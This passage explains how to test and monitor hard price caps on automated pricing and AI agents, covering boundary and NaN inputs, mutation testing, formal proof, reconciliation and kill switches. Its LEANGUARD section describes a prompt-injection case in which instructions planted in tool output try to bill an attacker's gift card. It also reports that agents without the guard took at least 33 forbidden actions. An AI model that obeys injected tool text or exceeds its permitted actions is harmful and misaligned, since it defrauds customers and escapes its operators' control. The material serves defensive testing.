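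Most random tests also don't exercise the cap. Suppose the cap binds in 0.1% of cases. Among 10,000 random tests, only about ten will have a proposed price above the cap, and the other 9,990 would pass even if the company had deleted the clamp. Ten clean results can't rule out a clamp that fails in about 26% of the cases above the cap, a figure calculated exactly because 3/n is slightly off for so few cases. Engineers learn much more if they propose a price above the cap in all 10,000 tests. A clean result then supports a failure rate below 0.03% among such cases, or 0.00003% of all decisions.

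The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the decisions the system will make. Ten thousand fares from one stormy evening aren't independent, because they share the same weather. A sample from ordinary evenings is weak evidence about a storm. Suppose a faulty clamp misses one in ten proposals above the cap. If 0.1% of proposals exceed the cap, the violation rate is 0.01%, and 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault. If 20% exceed it in a storm, the same clamp overcharges 2% of riders, which is 200 times the earlier rate. After an update, the old result no longer applies, because the company is no longer running the program it tested.

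### Choosing the inputs deliberately

Since a clamp is only a few lines long, engineers can choose inputs that are likely to reveal a mistake in those lines. For the $60 fare cap, a short list might look like this:

| Proposed fare | Correct result | Mistake the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $59.99 | Charge $59.99 | The clamp lowers permitted fares |
| $60.00 | Charge $60.00 | The software refuses a fare exactly at the cap |
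| $60.01 | Charge $60.00 | Rounding lets an extra cent through |
| −$5.00 | Refuse | The software checks only the upper limit |
| No value | Refuse | The software reads a missing fare as zero |
| Not-a-number | Refuse | The software compares something that has no size |
| £50.00 | Convert before checking, or refuse | The software ignores the currency |

Boundary tests matter because "below" and "at most" are easy to confuse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* contains one sample rule that permits refunds below $500 and another that forbids refunds above $1,000. The first rule doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, but the second doesn't forbid one of exactly $1,000. The programmer has to know whether the company wants to allow a refund equal to the limit. The first rule also permits a refund of −$50 unless another check stops it.

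*Not-a-number*, or NaN, is a value that many programs produce when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero. Whether a program tests if NaN is above or below a number, the result is "false", as OpenSSF's *CWE-230*, a guide to secure programming, demonstrates. This makes two versions of a shopper's $75 limit behave differently:

- If the price is greater than 75, refuse. Otherwise, buy.
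- If the price is at most 75, buy. Otherwise, refuse.

A price check can be written to refuse if the price is above the cap and otherwise buy, or to buy if the price is at or below the cap and otherwise refuse. The two versions give the same result for every ordinary number, but if the price is NaN ("not a number"), the first buys and the second refuses. A clamp, which reduces any value above the cap to the cap, has a similar problem. In Python, min(60, NaN) returns 60 but min(NaN, 60) returns NaN. The proof that a clamp never exceeds the cap assumes that both values are numbers, so the software has to check this first.

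OSV's *CVE-2026-82734* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that a field for decimal numbers in Ash, a toolkit for building applications, accepted NaN ("not a number") and infinity, which could bypass the field's limits. The entry rates the severity as low, but the consequences would depend on what an application used the limit for. Zealynx's *F-2026-0009* describes a related flaw that the security auditor found in a betting site. The site accepted bets as text and converted them to numbers. Text such as "0xff", a programmer's way of writing 255, could get past the minimum and maximum bet. Zealynx recommended accepting only real numbers and checking the limits after the conversion, and the site fixed the flaw.

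A currency test should use an amount that is under the cap in one currency and over it in another. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £50 is $65, so a program that checks it against a $60 cap by comparing 50 with 60 gives the wrong answer. Tests should also include Japanese yen, which have no cents, because a program that treats every amount as hundredths would read 6,000 yen as 60. These tests can't show whether the exchange rate is current, and like any fixed list of inputs, they miss mistakes that the testers didn't anticipate.

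### Letting software generate the inputs

In *property-based testing*, engineers state what must be true for every input, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for a counterexample. For the fare cap, they could require that the rider never pays more than $60, that a valid fare of $60 or less goes through unchanged, and that an invalid fare never leads to a charge. Without the second requirement, a program that charged everyone $0 would pass.

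The generator should produce many fares near and above the cap, as well as missing and malformed ones. If it imitates ordinary traffic, it will test the cap as rarely as a random sample does. Generated tests also can't detect a mistake in the requirement. If the engineers leave the booking fee out of the requirement, the program will confirm thousands of times that the fare without the fee is at most $60.

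Engineers can also test a program by comparing it with a simpler version. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers of Cedar, AWS's language for access rules, wrote a simple model of it alongside the faster program that customers use. They ran both on random inputs and checked that the answers matched. This found subtle bugs before release, but it misses any mistake that both versions share.

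### Tests of timing and failure

A test that sends one request at a time can't find a race between two agents that share a budget. To look for one, engineers send two $60 purchases against a $100 budget at nearly the same moment and check that only one succeeds. If both requests arrive at random moments within a second, and the race occurs only when they are less than a thousandth of a second apart, a single attempt has about a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. They can avoid running so many by using a test copy of the software with a pause added between reading the balance and updating it, which makes the race happen almost every time. But a test on one computer won't reveal that the London and New York offices keep separate records.

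Other tests break something the check depends on. Engineers can switch off the enforcement point, delay its answer beyond the time limit or make it return invalid output, and in each case no payment should go through. To test a relative cap, they can freeze the reference price at yesterday's value. The software should detect the old timestamp and stop using the price after a set time. Without that rule, it would keep calculating the cap from an outdated price.

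Failures that involve an outside company are harder to reproduce. A test system may not include the card network that approves a purchase when it can't reach the card issuer, and a wallet's spending policy may not apply on a test network.

### Breaking the guardrail on purpose

All these tests could pass because the cap works or because the tests are too weak. *Mutation testing* distinguishes the two. Engineers make copies of the software, put one mistake into each copy and run all the tests on it. They might change the cap from 60 to 600, delete the clamp, apply it before the booking fee is added or approve the payment when the check doesn't respond. For each copy, at least one test should fail. If the tests all pass on the copy that adds the fee after the clamp, the engineers need a test that includes a fee.

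Some code changes don't affect the result. Suppose a programmer writes a clamp as "if the fare is greater than 60, charge 60". Changing "greater than" to "at least" gives the same result, because a fare of exactly $60 stays $60. No test can detect that change, so someone has to recognise it as harmless. In a shopper's check, though, the same change would wrongly refuse a purchase at exactly the limit.

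Mutation testing shows only whether tests catch the mistakes that engineers or their tools insert. Changing the clamp in the ride app, for example, won't reveal that the phone-booking tool bypasses it.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, not just the ones tested. For a clamp, an engineer defines the fare and the cap as whole numbers of cents and writes out the two-case argument for min. A program called a *proof assistant* then checks every step. Whole numbers don't include NaN, so the proof doesn't need to handle it, provided the software rejects any other kind of value before the clamp.

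In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) applied formal proof to the actions of AI agents. They wrote rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, LEANGUARD reads the relevant facts from the company's database and checks the request against the rules. It allows the action only if a rule permits it, all requirements hold, no prohibition applies and no data is missing. Before running the tool, it reserves any budget the action needs, and it keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown.

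In one example, a customer exchanges a product, and an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD refuses because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. Adding a false claim that the customer agreed wouldn't help the attacker, because LEANGUARD doesn't accept text from a tool as evidence of consent.

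Sankar and colleagues proved that every action LEANGUARD allows satisfies the rules. They also tested it on simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, with agents running on five small and medium-sized models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without LEANGUARD and none with it, and it blocked 1,702 attempts. They completed 72.7% of tasks without LEANGUARD and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when it refused without an explanation.

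The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same rules decided what LEANGUARD blocked and what counted as a violation. As a more independent check, a language model compared the agents' actions with the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with it. The researchers examined the 88 flagged conversations from the runs with explanations and found that the language model had made mistakes, but also that the Lean rules left out some requirements and that some records of customer consent were wrong. A separate model had simulated the confirmation screen. The proof covers none of these problems, and it assumes that every action passes through LEANGUARD and that the database supplies correct facts.

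A second experiment, on attacks that give agents malicious instructions directly, shows that strict rules can also block legitimate tasks. LEANGUARD reduced the attack success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not change it, so most tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

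Companies can already buy a less ambitious kind of formal checking. In March 2026, Amazon released a policy engine for agents with rules written in Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Before a rule takes effect, software converts it into a formula and checks it for mistakes, such as permitting everything or contradicting another rule. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 to certain customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 to the same customers. The prohibition wins, so the agent can't give them any refund, a mistake that a test would miss if it only counted refunds above the limit.

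The same software can compare two versions of the rules across all possible requests. In another example, a rule excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount. An engineer changes it to exclude them only in orders of more than 200. The change looks stricter because it adds a condition, but it permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have refused. The software labels the new version "more permissive". It would presumably do the same if someone raised a price cap from $60 to $600, but the result wouldn't show whether the company intended the increase.

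Cedar leaves out loops and stored values so that software can analyse its rules. A Cedar rule therefore can't keep a running total, so to enforce a daily budget, another program must supply the amount already spent. That program needs its own tests for race conditions and late records.

### Comparing proposed, approved and charged prices

Once the system is in use, the company can check the cap against real payments. For every sale, it needs the price the model proposed, the price the enforcement point approved and the amount the customer paid. *Reconciliation* means matching these records and explaining any differences.

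| Proposed | Approved | Charged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340 | $60 | $60 | The clamp worked |
| $340 | $60 | $66 | Billing added a fee after the check |
| $340 | $340 | $340 | The clamp didn't run, or used the wrong cap |
| $22 | No record | $22 | The sale bypassed the check |
| $45 | $45 | No record | The payment failed or hasn't arrived yet |

The fourth sale is within the cap but is still a serious finding, because the next sale on the same route could be for $340. The *violation rate*, the share of executed decisions that break the cap, does not include this sale, so the company should count payments without an approval separately.

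The charged amount has to come from the bank or payment company. If the pricing software writes all three numbers, a mistake in that software can make them agree. The cap should also come from an independent source, namely the value that management approved. If someone entered $600 in the software's table instead of $60, comparing charges with that table would show no violations.

A flaw in a payment program for the Solana blockchain shows why the final amount matters. According to Snyk's *Improper Validation of Specified Quantity in Input Affecting kora-lib package* (2026), the program credited customers with the full value of a payment, although a transfer fee had reduced what it received. Each record could look correct on its own, but comparing the amount credited with the amount received would have revealed the loss.

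Reconciliation finds a violation only after the customer has paid, so the longer the delay, the more customers a fault can affect. A company that sells 1,000 trips an hour and compares records once a day could overcharge up to 24,000 riders before anyone notices. In finance, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, and to do so in real time if they receive those records in real time.

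### Reading the binding rate

The *binding rate* is the share of proposed decisions that would break the cap. To measure it, the software has to store each proposal before the clamp changes it. Otherwise a $340 proposal and a $60 proposal look the same in the records.

If the fashion platform with 17,000 pricing decisions a day had a binding rate of 0.1%, its cap would bind about 17 times on a normal day. If the decisions were independent, that number would usually vary by about four in either direction, so a day with 34 would deserve a closer look. In practice, proposals above a cap tend to cluster during storms or shortages, so a company should compare each day with similar past days.

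When more proposed prices exceed the cap, more customers depend on the clamp, though they aren't necessarily paying too much, because the clamp may have lowered every one of those prices. The cause could be higher costs or demand, a faulty update, an outdated reference price, a cap that someone lowered by mistake, or an outsider manipulating the model. The timing and pattern of the increase help to identify the cause. An increase that begins minutes after an update and affects only the servers running the new version suggests that the update is at fault. Higher costs push many proposals slightly above the cap, whereas confusing dollars with cents multiplies prices by 100.

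If higher costs keep fares at $60 all evening, a ride company should also check how many riders are getting a car.

An unexpected fall can be more worrying. If the platform normally sees 17 such proposals a day, a day with none would be almost impossible by chance. Perhaps someone raised the cap to ten times its value, or the proposals are taking a route where they aren't counted. A small shop with 500 decisions a day would expect only one such proposal every two days. By the 3/n arithmetic, it would have to go six days without one before their absence was good evidence of a problem, so it needs a more direct test.

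### Sending test violations through the live system

The company can regularly propose a price above the cap in the live system and check that the enforcement point stops it. A ride company could book a trip from an account it owns, set the model's output to $61 and confirm that the charge is $60. An engineer could test a shopper's $75 limit by trying to spend $76 at a shop the company controls. If the limit fails, the company pays itself and loses only the transaction fee. It should get the payment provider's permission first, because the provider might mistake the tests for fraud.

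The test has to follow the same route as a real sale. If the enforcement code can recognise a test, it may handle it differently, so only the accounting system should know which sales to exclude from the company's figures. Someone also has to make sure that leftover test data can't affect real decisions. It is better to give the test account its own small budget, because a failed test that drew on the shared budget could use up money that real purchases need.

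Testing each server every five minutes means 288 tests a day per server and limits how long a complete failure can go unnoticed. These tests may still miss a fault that affects only some products. Each known route, including the phone-booking tool, needs its own tests, and finding routes nobody knew about requires reconciliation.

### When to stop the system

Staff should agree in advance on when to stop the system, because this is hard to decide calmly during an emergency. They should stop it after any confirmed charge above the cap, even one that is only a dollar too high. Although a model that merely tends to obey may break the cap by chance, an overcharge that gets past a clamp means that one of the conditions for the guarantee has failed, and the next overcharge could be much larger. Staff should also stop the system if they find a payment without an approval, a failed test violation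 or a cap that differs from the approved value. If the binding rate rises, they can usually investigate while the system keeps running, because the cap is still working.

If staff know which route or server is at fault, they can stop only that part. Otherwise they have to stop everything. A ride company can prepare a fixed fare table so that riders can still get home while the pricing model is off. The person on duty should be able to stop the system alone but should need a second person's approval to restart it.

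RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so fast detection matters. The rule also requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a control that automatically switches off a trading strategy after a set number of repetitions and keeps it off until a designated employee switches it back on. Such a control might have stopped Knight's Power Peg long before 45 minutes had passed.

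### What the rules already require

No general law requires companies to test the price caps in their software, but some industries have rules about similar limits.

In the US, the SEC penalised Knight under Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct market access to review their risk controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and to document the review. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply and that the review took place, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

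The rule doesn't prescribe particular tests. But FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US brokers, says in *Market Access Rule* that periodic testing of the controls is the basis for the chief executive's certification. FINRA's *Market Access* suggests that firms ask whether temporary changes to a credit limit are reversed automatically and on time. Asking that question could have helped Citigroup's London firm with the control it loosened during the pandemic.

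RTS 6 requires trading firms in the EU to test an algorithm before they start using it or change it substantially. They must check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it still works under market stress. They have to run these tests separately from their live systems, set limits on the price, value and number of orders, and get approval from someone chosen by senior management. They must also record who made and who approved each important software change.

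Every year the firm must assess its systems and controls. Its risk management department writes a validation report, the firm's internal auditors check it if it has any, and senior management approves it. The assessment must include a test of the systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test shows whether the controls keep working on a very busy day, but it doesn't replace a test with absurd inputs, such as Citigroup's mistaken order, which was more than 7,000 times the intended size.

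Some of the required limits are close to the hard guardrails described here. Firms must block orders outside set price ranges, and they must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. The second rule would have closed the gap in Knight's position limits, which did not count waiting orders. But RTS 6 also lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. A limit with this exception is a soft guardrail, though much stricter than a warning that a trader can dismiss with a click.

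The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, according to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, notes that car and property insurance are outside this category. For high-risk systems, the Act sets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Companies also need a quality management system and must monitor the AI after its release. The Act's requirements don't include a maximum premium, but an insurer that has a cap would still have good reason to include it in its tests and records.

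Insurers assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act, without an outside auditor, as the blog Burning Cost explains. The blog also argues that a simple statistical formula with a fixed structure may not count as AI under the Act. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association, says the European Commission's draft guidelines should help settle which models are covered.

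These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer could therefore keep using an old pricing model for years without meeting the requirements, and would have a reason to avoid major updates, including ones that might make the model safer.
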